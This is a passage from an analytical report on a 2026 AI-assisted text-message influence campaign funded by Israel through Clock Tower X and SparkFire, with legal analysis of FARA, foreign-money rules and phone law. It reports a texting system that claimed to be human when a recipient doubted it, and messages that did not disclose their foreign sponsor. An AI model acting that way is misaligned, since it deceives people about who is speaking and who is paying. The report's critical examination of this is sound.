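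Estimates of the campaign's size grew as reporters learned more. In February, Responsible Statecraft could not estimate it. At the end of May, Cleveland-Stout and Sweet still called the scale unknown, though SparkFire advertised that it could reach millions of people. In July, the *Journal* reported millions of texts, sent under names such as Emma, Sarah and John. In August, KBIA, a public radio station in Missouri, carried an interview with Maggie Severns, a *Journal* reporter. The introduction to the interview gave the figure as millions of phones.

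Millions of texts could have gone to a much smaller number of phones, since one person could receive several. Jessica, for example, exchanged messages with John for three days. If each phone received an average of three texts, three million texts would have reached one million phones. SparkFire's sending records would show both numbers.

### The evidence connecting the texts to Israel

Responsible Statecraft first connected the texts to Clock Tower X through the links they contained. John sent Jessica a link to Allies for Peace, Tom sent Nate one to Allyvia, and several other recipients also reported links to Allyvia. Clock Tower X created both sites on Israel's behalf, and each site includes an acknowledgment of this.

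Links alone are moderate evidence, because anyone can share a public video. A church group or an enthusiastic volunteer could have sent people to Allyvia without speaking to Parscale. The timing makes this much less likely. Clock Tower X created the Allies for Peace channel in late October 2025 and uploaded the first video only two weeks before the mass texting began. An unconnected group would have had to find an obscure new channel almost immediately and then build a national texting operation around it. Many commenters on "Tunnels" also said the text campaign had sent them the link. The top comment was "I got this from a scam text too. Lmao".

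In one conversation, the sender went further and acknowledged that the campaign was "supported by Clock Tower X LLC on behalf of the State of Israel". This is close to a confession if a member of staff wrote it or chose it from a list of approved answers, but weaker evidence if a language model composed it freely, because such models sometimes make things up or agree with whatever a user suggests. Responsible Statecraft does not report what the recipient had asked. The wording closely follows the notice on Clock Tower X's websites, with "supported" in place of "distributed", so it was probably either a prepared answer or a paraphrase of that notice. Either way, whoever set up the system had most likely given it Clock Tower X's material.

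The name "Friends for Peace" appears in FactSignal's footer, both in the copy from May and on an earlier page that Clock Tower X (2026) filed on 26 March. In the May copy, it looks like a heading for the list of sister sites, which would make it the firm's own label for the network. The footer also links to mobile terms and conditions, which companies usually publish when they run a text-messaging service. A blog about media coverage of Gaza would otherwise have little use for them. The footer is hard to explain if Clock Tower X had no connection with the texts, though the page does not mention them directly.

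Evidence of payments came only on 28 May 2026, when Cleveland-Stout and Sweet reported on a FARA filing that listed Clock Tower X's payments to its contractors, including $6 million to SparkFire. Ynet, citing the *Journal*, gives a figure of $6.5 million by mid-May. The difference could be due to rounding or a later payment, and it doesn't affect the question of who paid.

Those payments were about 40% of the roughly $15 million that Havas had passed to Clock Tower X for Israel. They were more than the nearly $5 million that went to Portman Road Strategies, Mike Shields's firm, and at least ten times what Clock Tower X spent on advertising through Salem's subsidiary. Far more of the traceable money went to text messages than to the attempt to influence ChatGPT, which has often been the focus of news coverage of Parscale's work.

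The filing is strong evidence that Israeli government money reached SparkFire, an AI texting company, but weaker evidence about any particular text, because SparkFire has other customers and a payment record does not include the messages. Cleveland-Stout and Sweet connected the company to the Friends for Peace texts, but neither SparkFire nor Parscale answered their questions.

SparkFire and Parscale both responded to the *Wall Street Journal*, whose investigation ynet summarised on 19 July, two days before the Arizona primary. SparkFire's spokesperson described how its staff took part in the conversations. When the reporters asked whether Friends for Peace was a real organisation, Parscale replied, "What do you define as a real organization?" In the published accounts, neither denied involvement in the texts, although people who had nothing to do with them would be expected to.

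The *Journal*'s investigation is not entirely independent of the earlier ones, since public filings already showed the payments to SparkFire. The *Journal* mainly contributed by getting those responses and finding further recipients such as Surdut. Axios had also reported in April, before the payments to SparkFire became public, that Parscale's team was running a text messaging campaign for Israel.

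By late July the evidence connecting Israel to the texts was strong, even without SparkFire's contract or sending records. Israel paid Clock Tower X through Havas, Clock Tower X paid SparkFire, and SparkFire ran the texts. The texts Newkirk received used the name Friends for Peace and opened almost the same way as Jessica's, so there is little reason to think they came from anyone else. It is less clear how closely Israeli officials supervised the wording. The contract gave Israel a supervisory role, but no public document shows an official approving a text.

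### How much of the writing AI did

According to ynet, the *Journal* found that AI wrote the messages. But Calcalist's *Israel’s new influence campaign brings AI into the battle for American opinion*, which summarises the same investigation, reports that the conversations were generated "with the help of" AI, which could also mean that a worker edited drafts or picked from suggested replies.

In February, Iorio thought a chatbot, perhaps a "somewhat rudimentary" one, could have generated many of the texts, but she did not rule out that workers had chosen prepared messages or used a tool to write their replies. She was confident only that the exchanges were "clearly automated or prescripted in some way" and were not genuine conversations with a person.

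SparkFire told the *Journal* that "human team members are involved throughout the conversation process and interact directly with recipients". This does not rule out that AI wrote messages. "Involved throughout" could mean that staff typed every reply, approved what the software had drafted, or stepped in when a conversation went wrong. SparkFire also had reason to emphasize its AI in marketing, where it has to convince customers that the AI does something ordinary texting services can't, and to emphasize its staff when a reporter asked about deceptive bots.

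Staff could have had a real part in the replies, although software would have had to send the opening texts. Suppose SparkFire contacted five million phones and 2% of the recipients replied, the response rate Mitchell gives for another vendor's texts. That would produce 100,000 conversations. If each took ten minutes of staff time, about eight people could handle them all in a year, and $6.5 million would easily cover their wages.

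The better evidence that AI was used is SparkFire's description of its own product and the style of the messages. SparkFire sells a service in which AI contacts people and analyses their replies, and Clock Tower X paid it at least $6 million for its work. Surdut, Iorio and Newkirk, who told The American Prospect he thought he was dealing with a chatbot, all described exchanges that felt mechanical. By 2026 good language models could hold a much more natural conversation than the one Surdut described, so the repetition may reflect tight limits on what the software could write. A client like Israel's Foreign Ministry would have good reason to want such limits.

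AI therefore very likely wrote or selected much of what people received, though SparkFire's staff may have taken part in some or all of the conversations. Whether a person was replying matters most in exchanges like Surdut's. She told the sender that she didn't think she was talking to a real person, and the sender tried to persuade her that she was. If software produced that reply, rather than an employee, SparkFire was deceiving her. Surdut told the *Journal* that she would not want such a conversation with AI even for a cause she believed in.

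### The 45% conversion rate

SparkFire claims that its messaging had a 45% conversion rate. Responsible Statecraft took this to suggest that the AI persuaded almost half of the people who received its texts, but the figure almost certainly means something much less impressive. If the AI did persuade almost half of recipients, a few million texts could transform American opinion of Israel.

In marketing, a conversion happens when someone does what the sender wanted, such as buying a product, clicking a link, answering a question or agreeing to receive more messages. None of these requires a change of mind. The published reports don't explain which action SparkFire counted. If the goal was to get people to open Allyvia, Nate would count as a conversion even if he closed the page in disgust.

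The rate also depends on whom the company leaves out. By Mitchell's figures, the other vendor sent about 71,000 texts, and 2% of the recipients replied. Nearly 14% of the people who engaged gave money, producing 115 contributions. An advertisement could truthfully report a conversion rate of almost 14%, or one contribution for every 617 texts, which is about 0.16%. If SparkFire's 45% refers only to people who answered, and 2% of recipients answer, it amounts to less than 1% of the people the company texted.

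Even an accurate count of people who ended a conversation by agreeing with John would not measure persuasion. People who dislike the first message tend to ignore it or text "stop", so those who remain are friendlier to begin with. Some will agree just to end the exchange politely. To find out whether the texts changed anyone's opinion, SparkFire would have to randomly assign people to receive them or not, later ask both groups the same questions, and compare the answers. None of the reporting on SparkFire mentions such a test.

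The few reactions reporters collected were mostly hostile. Chantel told Responsible Statecraft that she found it "fascinating and disturbing" how Israel tried to justify what she called genocidal actions. Lachlan, the student in Indiana, thought he might be messaging "some Israeli guy". These recipients are no more representative than those in SparkFire's statistic, since satisfied recipients have little reason to contact a journalist. But their reactions show that the texts could irritate people they were meant to persuade.

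### What Clock Tower X disclosed

None of the opening texts that reporters have quoted mentions the Israeli government. A recipient could identify the sponsor by following a link and then either reading to the bottom of a web page or watching a video to the end. The conversation that named Clock Tower X is the only reported one in which a text itself identified the sponsor. A lawyer who specialises in FARA told Responsible Statecraft that if Clock Tower X was behind the messages, the conspicuous statement should have been in the texts.

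The statement Clock Tower X puts on its web pages is 165 characters long, and Jessica's first text was about 140. Adding the statement would have more than doubled the text's length and probably discouraged many people from answering. That may explain the omission, but phones can display longer texts, and John could have sent the statement with the first link.

Clock Tower X labeled its material in its emails. An email that Clock Tower X (2026) filed on 28 June carries the statement in capital letters above a placeholder for the recipient's first name, followed by a request to watch a video and forward the message to three friends. Another message that Clock Tower X (2026) filed that month has the same notice and a link to the Allies for Peace website. People on the firm's email list therefore learned who was paying, but people who answered a text from John generally had to work it out for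 themselves.

The texts' wording may be in the copies of its material that Clock Tower X files with the Justice Department. It had made more than 170 such filings by August 2026. Six of them, from March to August, contain emails, web articles, the sign-up form and a schedule of social media posts, but no script for a text conversation. One of the others may well contain a script. But if AI composed replies during the conversations, a script would show only part of what people received.

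None of the six urges a vote for or against anyone. The sign-up form praises Donald Trump's leadership on peace in the Middle East, and an article about data centres cites Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, but neither refers to an election. They come closest to the argument between Stanton and Newkirk when they discuss military aid. One of the June emails praises Israel for deciding to phase down its reliance on American aid. A post scheduled for 4 August, in *Calendar List View Export* (2026), is about what America gets back for the billions it sends. Aid to Israel was at issue in Congress that summer, but these are issue messages and would make as much sense in a district with no primary.

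None of the texts that reporters have quoted mentions a candidate, a party or an election either. Their questions are about Israel, Gaza, the news people read and the peace talks with Iran. Only a small number of the millions of texts have been published, so others could have mentioned a candidate or an election, especially if a recipient brought up a local race and the software had to respond.

SparkFire does election work for other customers, and that work appears in different records. The political committee Jefferson Rising filed its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) with the Federal Election Commission on 5 August. The report lists $110,335 to SparkFire for text messages concerning the candidate James Talarico of Texas. An independent expenditure is money that an outside group spends to expressly urge voters to elect or defeat a candidate, without coordinating with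 a campaign. Clock Tower X paid SparkFire about 59 times as much for the Israel work and disclosed those payments to the Justice Department as publicity for a foreign government.

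## The complaint of June 2026, checked claim by claim

Newkirk said in his video that he had just dropped off the complaint at Mayes's office. Raw Story reported the video on 14 June but gave no date for the filing, which probably took place earlier that month. On 26 May, Newkirk attacked Stanton over Gaza at length on Arizona PBS without mentioning any texts. Axios's 12 June profile of the race doesn't mention the texts or the complaint either. In July, Newkirk told Dayen that he and others had started getting the messages "several weeks ago", which fits a start in late May or early June.

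No copy of the complaint appears to be public, so what is known about it comes from the video and Newkirk's interviews. It is unclear which laws he cited, or whether he attached screenshots or the names of other recipients. A single dated screenshot showing the sender's number would have let investigators compare that number with the four that Responsible Statecraft had already linked to the campaign.

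In the video, Newkirk said Israel was funding "AI political persuasion texts that are hitting voters in our district". He also said that Friends for Peace did not exist and that Parscale was "the one who is sending these texts". Early voting began on 24 June, ten days after Raw Story's report, so Mayes would have had to investigate quickly to protect the election as Newkirk asked.

He had good reason to want publicity. By 30 June he had raised $151,000, while Stanton had raised over $2 million, and Democratic operatives told Axios that they didn't consider him a serious threat. Filing a complaint is cheap, and this one brought him coverage in national left-leaning outlets such as Raw Story and Zeteo. He also used the complaint against Stanton. He told Dayen that he had tracked Stanton down at a health care event and asked him to "denounce election interference", among other things, and that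 Stanton left without answering.

The complaint could still be true. Reporters with no stake in who won the primary had published much of what Newkirk alleged before he filed.

### Israel, Parscale and AI

The claim that Israel paid for the texts is well documented, because public filings show Israeli money passing through Havas and Clock Tower X to SparkFire. There is a small gap between the last known payment to SparkFire, in mid-May, and Newkirk's texts, which probably arrived soon afterwards. But nothing suggests that SparkFire stopped work in between, and the *Wall Street Journal* was still describing the campaign in July.

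Newkirk seems to have overstated the cost. JTA's *Pro-Israel incumbent Greg Stanton easily wins Arizona Democratic primary for House seat* (2026) reports that he pointed to a $45 million text message campaign, though the wording may be JTA's. Clock Tower X's whole arrangement with Israel, including advertising and websites, is worth roughly that much. Calcalist puts SparkFire's share at $6.5 million by mid-May, about a seventh of that.

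Newkirk's claim that Parscale was sending the texts is close to the truth. The Intercept (2026) describes SparkFire as the company leading the mass texting campaign, so Parscale's firm hired the sender. The difference would matter to an investigator because SparkFire should have the records of who received which texts. Newkirk never mentions SparkFire in his published remarks about the complaint, even though its role had become public about two weeks before Raw Story's report. If the complaint doesn't mention SparkFire either, it omits the company best placed to confirm or refute his most serious charge.

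The use of AI is less certain than the payments, because SparkFire says its staff took part. Still, Newkirk's claim is very likely true of much of what people received. He was less careful in the video than with Dayen, to whom he described only an impression.

Much of the early evidence on all three points came from Responsible Statecraft, whose publisher, the Quincy Institute, criticises US policy on Israel. The magazine's interpretations therefore deserve some caution, and its reading of SparkFire's conversion rate was generous. But the payments appear in Clock Tower X's public filings, and Axios also reported on the texting campaign in April.

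### Did the texts reach voters in the district?

Voters in the district almost certainly received the texts, though the direct evidence is little more than Newkirk's word. He says he received them himself. He lives in Tempe, inside the district, and told Arizona Agenda that he had voted for Stanton every time. He told Dayen that others had received the texts too, but the published accounts don't name anyone else in the district.

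The size of the campaign makes his claim easy to believe. KBIA puts the number of phones in the millions. If the true figure was three million, spread evenly over the 435 congressional districts, each district would have nearly 7,000 of them. Even if SparkFire had reached Arizona's 4th District at a quarter of that rate, about 1,700 people there would have heard from Friends for Peace.

The same arithmetic weakens the claim that Newkirk was targeted. He and some of his acquaintances would probably have received these texts even if nobody at SparkFire, Clock Tower X or the Israeli Foreign Ministry had heard of him.

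### Did the senders single out this primary?

Newkirk was guessing when he told Dayen that the texts seemed more common in primaries where Israel was a major issue. JTA also quotes him speculating that the senders might favour areas "where AIPAC is more invested".

The suggestion about AIPAC does not fit his own race very well. AIPAC has a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. But Dayen reported that the super PAC that helped Stanton in July was an affiliate of Leading the Future, which the AI industry funds. The affiliate spent $227,000 on television and streaming advertisements and text messages supporting Stanton. If the senders of the Israel texts had been following AIPAC's election spending, other races would have been better targets than the one in Tempe.

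It is more plausible that they concentrated on places where Israel was a live issue, but Newkirk's impression could also come from how people report such texts. Most people delete an odd message from a stranger. Recipients are more likely to notice the message, take a screenshot and send it to a candidate's campaign if he is talking about Gaza every day. Two districts could therefore receive the same number of texts but produce very different numbers of reports. Newkirk also knew many people who cared about Gaza, and he would have heard mostly from them.

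The campaign's timing and reach also make it less likely that anyone built it for this race. The texts began in November 2025, about four months before Newkirk became a candidate. By early February, Responsible Statecraft had found recipients in at least six other states, none of whom could have voted in his primary.

This does not rule out a later decision to send extra texts to Arizona. Havas's June order set fees from April onwards at three times the original monthly rate, and the texts reached Newkirk in roughly the same period. The extra money could have paid for more texts everywhere, including in his district, without anyone targeting the district. But the order covers "Digital Advertising", and it is unclear how much of the money went on texting.

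Israel's choice of audience does little to settle the claim. Much of Parscale's work was for young conservatives, and Israel had reason to court them. In a March 2026 Pew poll, 57% of Republicans aged 18 to 49 had an unfavourable opinion of Israel. Registered Republicans cannot vote in Arizona's Democratic primary, so winning them back would not have helped Stanton in July. But Israel had reason to worry about Democrats too. Sludge (2025), an investigative site that covers money in politics, described sympathy for Palestinians as surging among Democrats and younger voters when the contracts began. Axios pointed out that Israel depends on support from both parties.

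SparkFire could largely settle the question by disclosing how many people it texted in each district, when it texted them, and which party they belonged to, because the two explanations predict different patterns in those records.

| Record | A national mailing | A mailing aimed at this primary |
|---|---|---|
| Share of phones texted | About the same as in similar districts | Clearly higher than in similar districts |
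| Dates | Rise and fall with the national total | A rise after Newkirk entered in March or near early voting, then a drop after 21 July |
| Party of recipients | The same mix as on the rest of the national list | Mostly Democrats and independents, unlike the rest of the list |

A high rate in the district would not be enough by itself to support the claim. Tempe is home to Arizona State University, one of the largest universities in the country, and Clock Tower X's original contract required most of its content to suit Gen Z. A national list of young adults would therefore include an unusually large number of people in Tempe, regardless of who was running for Congress. The right comparison would be with other university districts, especially those with no contested Democratic primary.

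Party registration might be the best clue to whether the texts were aimed at the primary. Republicans slightly outnumber Democrats in the district and 35% of voters belong to neither party, so a mailing that ignored party would send about a third of its texts to Republicans. Independents can vote in the Democratic primary, but Republicans can't. Someone trying to help Stanton could easily have left Republicans out, because campaigns routinely buy voter lists that include party registration. If SparkFire had texted Republicans elsewhere but not in this district, the difference would be hard to explain except by the primary.

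Without the records, researchers could ask voters whether they remember the texts, but they would need large samples. Suppose 30 of 1,000 people surveyed in this district remembered one, and 20 of 1,000 did in a similar district. The rate would be 50% higher in this district, but a gap of ten people could easily be due to chance. The news coverage would also have made people in this district more likely to remember.

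Clock Tower X's public filings show no obvious effort around the primary. The U.S. Department of Justice index lists nine filings of its material between 3 and 20 July and eight between 22 July and 2 August, so the firm filed at least as often after the vote as before it. One of the last items filed before the primary, on 16 July, was an article from its site Culturavia about the growth of Israel's Christian population (Clock Tower X, 2026), which would be an unlikely choice for influencing Democrats in Phoenix that week. The filings are weak evidence about the texts, though, because the index does not record how many SparkFire sent or where.

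So the claim that the senders aimed at this primary is unsupported, though it could still be true. SparkFire's technology would have made this easy, since a company that targets messages at individuals could presumably also select people by district. But so could any company that sends political texts, and no public record shows that SparkFire did so here.

### Did Israel intend to change the outcome?

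Israel had a motive, because Newkirk wanted to end the military aid that Stanton kept voting for. A government paying to improve its image in the United States would presumably have preferred Stanton.

But the texts were a strange way to help Stanton. None of the texts that reporters have quoted names a candidate or mentions an election, so recipients would have had to connect them to the race themselves, and many who did might have become less likely to vote for him. About half of Democrats believed that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, and a text asking them about Israel could have reminded them of their main disagreement with Stanton. Newkirk clearly thought the subject helped his own campaign, since he raised it repeatedly.

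There was also little sign in early June that Stanton needed help from abroad. He had far more money than Newkirk, and the poll that put Newkirk within single digits came out only in July, from a group that backed Newkirk. A foreign government might act out of excessive caution, but concluding that Israel did so would require at least an instruction, a budget line or a message about the race. None has become public, and this is the least supported of Newkirk's claims.

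His claim to Dayen that Israel was trying to shape American public opinion has much stronger support. Clock Tower X's contract makes changes in Americans' sentiment a measure of success, and the texts argued Israel's case directly. According to Dayen, they also cast doubt on atrocities in Gaza. A Democrat who believed them might well have been less likely to vote for Newkirk, even if nobody in Israel or Ohio was thinking about his race.

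### AIPAC as Stanton's top contributor

In the same video, Newkirk claimed that AIPAC was Stanton's top contributor. This is false if one counts only the $6,000 that AIPAC gave directly, which is about 0.3% of what Stanton raised for the 2026 election. Other groups gave more. AFSCME, a union of public employees, gave $10,000, according to Legis1, a site that tracks Congress. In the 2024 election cycle, AIPAC gave him $10,000 directly, according to Legilist, as much as many other groups did and less than the $15,000 from a pilots' union.

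Direct gifts are a poor measure of AIPAC's importance, because federal law limits them. A political action committee, or PAC, can generally give a candidate no more than $5,000 for the primary and another $5,000 for the general election. A two-year total can be higher if it includes gifts for an earlier or later race. AIPAC legally gets around this limit by acting as a conduit. A supporter chooses a candidate and donates through AIPAC, whose PAC passes the money on. The donation counts towards the supporter's own limit instead of AIPAC's. If 100 people each gave Stanton $1,000 this way, he would receive $100,000 without AIPAC using any of its own $10,000 limit.

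Moore (2026), in *Here Is How Much AIPAC Has Given to Every Member of Congress*, found that AIPAC's PAC had channelled $45.9 million to members of Congress, other federal candidates and related committees by the end of July this election cycle. This total is unrelated to Clock Tower X's similar one. Nearly all of the money came from individual Americans who had named the recipient. AIPAC tells its supporters that donation records credit both the donor and AIPAC, which strengthens its relationship with the politicians who receive the money. It therefore seems fair to count these gifts when judging AIPAC's influence, as long as one makes clear that they are other people's money.

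Newkirk may have counted more than that. Dayen says Newkirk added in AIPAC donors who had also contributed to Stanton, which could include gifts that never went through AIPAC. Suppose a lawyer in Phoenix gives AIPAC $100 a year and gives Stanton $3,000 because she liked him as mayor. A count of everything AIPAC's donors gave would include her $3,000, even though it wasn't earmarked through AIPAC. A fair ranking would also have to treat Stanton's other supporters the same way, for instance by adding the personal gifts of AFSCME's members to the union's $10,000.

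Newkirk's figure of over $300,000 is also hard to compare with other totals because he did not give a period. If Stanton received it all for the 2026 election, it would be up to 15% of what he raised. The share is much smaller if it covers his whole time in Congress. His campaign raised nearly $2.8 million in the 2024 cycle alone, so $300,000 would be about 6% of the 2024 and 2026 totals combined. AIPAC could still be his largest donor on either basis, since most of his money came from many separate donors and the largest did not have to give very much. The claim is plausible if earmarked gifts are counted, but Newkirk's published remarks do not include the figures needed to confirm it.

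The ranking doesn't support his complaint either. AIPAC's donors are Americans who may lawfully give to candidates, and their support for Stanton is not evidence that Israel sent texts on his behalf. Their support also doesn't fully explain Stanton's votes, since JTA reports that more than a dozen members of Congress whom AIPAC had endorsed voted in July to cut aid to Israel. AIPAC then removed the option on its website to donate to those members.

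## What Arizona and federal law allowed officials to do

If the published accounts of the texts are accurate, Clock Tower X probably broke one federal law, FARA, which requires a foreign agent's materials to name the client behind them. Only the US Justice Department can enforce it, but Newkirk took his complaint to Arizona's attorney general. The federal ban on foreign money in elections is closer to what he alleged, but it almost certainly doesn't cover the texts that reporters have quoted. Arizona's two laws on AI in elections deal with faked images and voices of real people, which nobody has reported in this campaign.

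### The ban on foreign money

This ban began in 1966, when Congress barred agents of foreign governments from giving to candidates. In 1974 Congress extended the ban to all foreign citizens except permanent residents. In 2002 it extended the ban to spending on elections, after Senate investigators found that China's government had tried to influence American elections, partly by financing campaigns.

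The current ban, in the U.S. Code's *§ 30121. Contributions and donations by foreign nationals*, prohibits a "foreign national" from donating money or anything else of value in connection with a federal, state or local election, or paying for an "expenditure" or an "electioneering communication". Foreign nationals include foreign governments as well as individuals. The ban also covers indirect payments, so Israel could not avoid it by paying through Havas and two American firms. An electioneering communication is a radio or television advertisement, so paying for the texts would violate the ban only if it counted as a donation or an expenditure.

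A 2011 case, *Bluman v. Federal Election Commission*, narrowed the meaning of those words. Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian lawyer working in New York on a temporary visa, wanted to hand out flyers in Central Park supporting Barack Obama's re-election. Asenath Steiman, a doctor with Canadian and Israeli citizenship, wanted to give money to a Republican senator. They challenged the ban and lost. Brett Kavanaugh, who now sits on the Supreme Court, wrote the opinion for a three-judge federal court. He reasoned that a country may keep foreigners out of its election campaigns, just as it may keep them off juries, because both are part of how a political community governs itself.

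But Kavanaugh also held that the ban on spending covers only express advocacy, so foreign nationals may still pay for issue messages. The Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in 2012 without an opinion, so the justices have never said whether they agree with that reading.

Express advocacy includes any message that tells people how to vote, as well as the "functional equivalent" of such a message. A message counts as a functional equivalent only if it has "no reasonable interpretation other than as an appeal" to support or oppose a particular candidate. Kavanaugh took this test from a 2007 Supreme Court case about advertisements that urged people to contact their senators.

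Suppose a voter in Tempe had received this invented text in early July: "Hi, this is John with Friends for Peace. Greg Stanton stands with Israel and Noah Newkirk doesn't. Can Greg count on your vote by July 21?" The text asks for a vote for one candidate over another, so it would be illegal for Israel to pay for it. Deleting the question might not make the payment legal, because a text that compares two candidates just before a primary, with no other apparent purpose, is hard to read as anything but an appeal for one of them.

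A hypothetical text might read: "Hi, this is John with Friends for Peace. Congress is about to vote on aid to Israel. Did you know most of that money goes to American factories?" Stanton and Newkirk disagreed about this aid, so the text might have changed a few votes in the primary. It would still be an issue message, because a recipient could reasonably take it as an argument about a bill. The texts that reporters have quoted are even less like campaign messages, since they ask for people's views on Israel and mention neither a candidate nor a vote in Congress.

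The test is how a reasonable person would read the message, regardless of the sender's private motive. If SparkFire's records showed that it had sent extra texts to Newkirk's district, that would support his claim about targeting, but the texts would still be issue messages and probably legal under this ban. Coordination with Stanton's campaign would be different, because federal law can treat coordinated spending as a contribution. No public evidence suggests that his campaign had contact with the senders.

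AI text conversations complicate the test because a reply can be express advocacy even when the opening text is not. This would happen if someone answered the second invented text by asking whom to support on 21 July and the software replied "Stanton". A case based on a single stray reply, which would cost a fraction of a cent, would be weak, but it would be much stronger if the software had been instructed to recommend Stanton whenever someone asked. An investigator would therefore need the replies and the software's instructions as well as the opening texts.

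Critics of *Bluman* think it left far too much room for foreign governments to influence elections. Martin's *Regulating Foreign Political Advocacy* (2026) warns that they can anonymously spend billions of dollars on this if they avoid openly supporting or opposing candidates. But the spending isn't anonymous when a government hires an American publicist, because FARA requires the publicist to register. Reporters traced the money in this case through such a registration. The Campaign Legal Center's *Kavanaugh Decision Created Opening for Foreign Interference in U.S. Elections* argues that foreign governments only have to avoid phrases such as "Vote for Clinton". That slightly understates the ban, since a message can be express advocacy without such a phrase. But both are right on the main point that a foreign government may legally pay to make the case for its own policies to American voters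 during a campaign.

#### Who could enforce the ban in 2026

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the ban through civil cases. It has six seats and needs four members for a quorum, which it lost at the end of April 2025 and still lacked a year later. Without a quorum, it could not investigate suspected violations, issue fines or give formal legal guidance, according to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026). President Trump had nominated two Republicans in February 2026 to join the two remaining Democrats, but the Senate had not scheduled a confirmation hearing. In *Statement on One Year Without Quorum*, the commission's chair, Broussard (2026), urged the Senate to act, saying that six commissioners would be best but that the commission would accept four.

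Four commissioners would not have helped Newkirk much. Opening an investigation takes four votes, so a commission of two Democrats and two Republicans could act only if all of them agreed. FEC cases also tend to take many months, so a complaint filed in June was very unlikely to produce a ruling before the July primary.

People who think the Federal Election Commission (FEC) has failed to act on their complaint can sue it. If a court agrees and the commission still does nothing, they may sue the alleged violator themselves. In 2026 Senate Majority PAC, a Democratic group, sued the commission over a delay, and the commission responded on 6 April with its *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026).

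The Justice Department can prosecute knowing and wilful violations even when the FEC lacks a quorum, as Garrett (2025) pointed out in a report for Congress. The law also stays in force, and once the commission regains a quorum it could take up old violations, generally for five years after they occur. The lack of a quorum therefore gave Newkirk good reason not to expect quick action from the FEC, but the larger obstacle was that the known texts didn't break the law it enforces.

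### FARA and the missing notice

FARA fits the texts much better because it does not depend on a connection to an election. A registered agent who sends out "informational materials" for a foreign client must include a conspicuous statement that the agent is distributing them on the client's behalf and that more information is on file with the Justice Department. The requirement covers materials sent by any means of interstate commerce, including the phone network, whether a person or a program wrote them.

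Clock Tower X put the statement on its websites, and some of the texts linked to those sites. That probably doesn't satisfy the law, which requires the statement in the materials themselves, because a text is separate from the web page it links to. Someone can argue with "John" by text for days without opening a link. Responsible Statecraft's FARA lawyer also thought the statement belonged in the texts.

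Clock Tower X could argue that an opening text is not informational material, because it only asks for the recipient's views. FARA doesn't define the term, so this is a reasonable defence of the first message. It doesn't work for later messages, in which John defended the US relationship with Israel and told Jessica that much of what she saw about Gaza was fake. The firm could also argue that a text and its linked page form one message, but a statement at the end of a video that the recipient may never play is hardly conspicuous.

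FARA also requires agents to give the Justice Department copies of informational materials within 48 hours if the materials are meant for two or more people. The opening texts meet that description, but a reply that AI composes for Jessica alone may not. Congress passed FARA in 1938, when propaganda usually meant one pamphlet or broadcast for a large audience. If SparkFire's software chose from a list of approved answers, those answers went to many people and Clock Tower X should have filed them. If the software wrote a new reply each time, Clock Tower X could argue that it did not have to file the replies, which would keep them out of the public record.

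Only the US attorney general can enforce FARA, so neither Newkirk nor Mayes could sue under it. Wilfully leaving out the conspicuous statement is a minor offence, with a maximum of six months in prison and a $5,000 fine. Other wilful FARA violations carry up to five years in prison. The Justice Department can also ask a federal court to order an agent to comply.

In a memo to Justice Department staff on 5 February 2025, US Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal cases under FARA to conduct resembling traditional espionage by foreign governments. She told the unit that administers the law to concentrate on civil enforcement, regulation and public guidance, and she disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. A registered firm texting people about Israel bears little resemblance to espionage, so prosecutors following this policy would almost certainly not charge Clock Tower X.

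The memo did not change the law, and a later attorney general could withdraw it. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so an administration that took office in January 2029 could still prosecute over texts from 2026. Civil enforcement was available throughout. The lawyer who spoke to Responsible Statecraft expected that any action by the department would most likely be a letter asking Clock Tower X to comply. Such a letter would have taken the department little effort, and adding the notice to the texts would have fixed the main problem.

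### Phone law

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) prohibits using an automatic dialling system or an artificial or prerecorded voice to call a mobile phone without the owner's consent. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has long treated texts as calls for this purpose, and political messages to mobile phones are not exempt. The national do-not-call list, a separate part of the law, covers only attempts to sell something, so adding a number to it does not stop political texts.

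Whether SparkFire needed consent to text people depends on how it got their numbers. In a 2021 case about Facebook, the Supreme Court held that an automatic dialling system must use a random or sequential number generator. A computer that texts a stored list generally doesn't qualify, even if it sends messages in bulk. SparkFire probably didn't need consent if it bought the numbers from data brokers, as one privacy lawyer suggested, but it did if its software generated them in sequence.

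The FCC's February 2024 ruling on AI has little bearing on the Friends for Peace texts. Issued soon after the New Hampshire calls that imitated President Biden, it confirmed that an AI-generated voice counts as an artificial voice under the TCPA. The texts had no voice. Some linked to videos with speech, but recipients had to open the link and press play, unlike people who answer a phone and hear a recording. Courts also no longer have to accept the FCC's interpretations of that law, following a 2025 Supreme Court decision.

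The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, used that freedom on 14 July 2026, a week before the Arizona primary. The case concerned texts and calls advertising home sleep tests from Blackstone Medical Services. Some recipients had joined the do-not-call list, and others had asked the company to stop. They sued under a provision for people who receive more than one unlawful "telephone call" in a year. The court ruled that this provision doesn't allow suits over texts (Maatman, Riley and Garippo, 2026, *Seventh Circuit Holds That The TCPA's Do-Not-Call Provision Does Not Cover Text*). The provision dates from 1991, when a telephone call meant communication by sound and nobody had yet sent a text message. The first was sent in 1992.

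The ruling binds federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, so it applies to Lachlan, the Indiana student who received a text, but not to Newkirk. Arizona is in the Ninth Circuit, which decided in an earlier 2026 case against the Republican National Committee that "any call", in a different part of the TCPA, does include texts. The disagreement hardly matters for Friends for Peace, which was not selling anything and so fell outside the do-not-call rules anyway.

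The TCPA gave Mayes one way to act without relying on her election powers. A state attorney general can sue in federal court over a pattern of unlawful calls "or other transmissions" to the state's residents and seek $500 for each violation. If SparkFire had sent one unlawful text to each of 1,700 phones in Newkirk's district, she could have sought $850,000. But she would have needed evidence that SparkFire generated the phone numbers it texted, and nothing reported so far suggests that it did.

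The New Hampshire calls were much easier to act against. Mayes and 50 other attorneys general warned the company behind them, Life Corporation, that it might be violating the TCPA and the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids disguising the source of a call to defraud or harm people. According to the Arizona Attorney General's Office, the company allegedly made its calls appear to come from New Hampshire political party officials and gave people false information about voting. "Friends for Peace" was a misleading name inside a text message, and there is no evidence that SparkFire faked the numbers it texted from.

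### The attorney general's election powers

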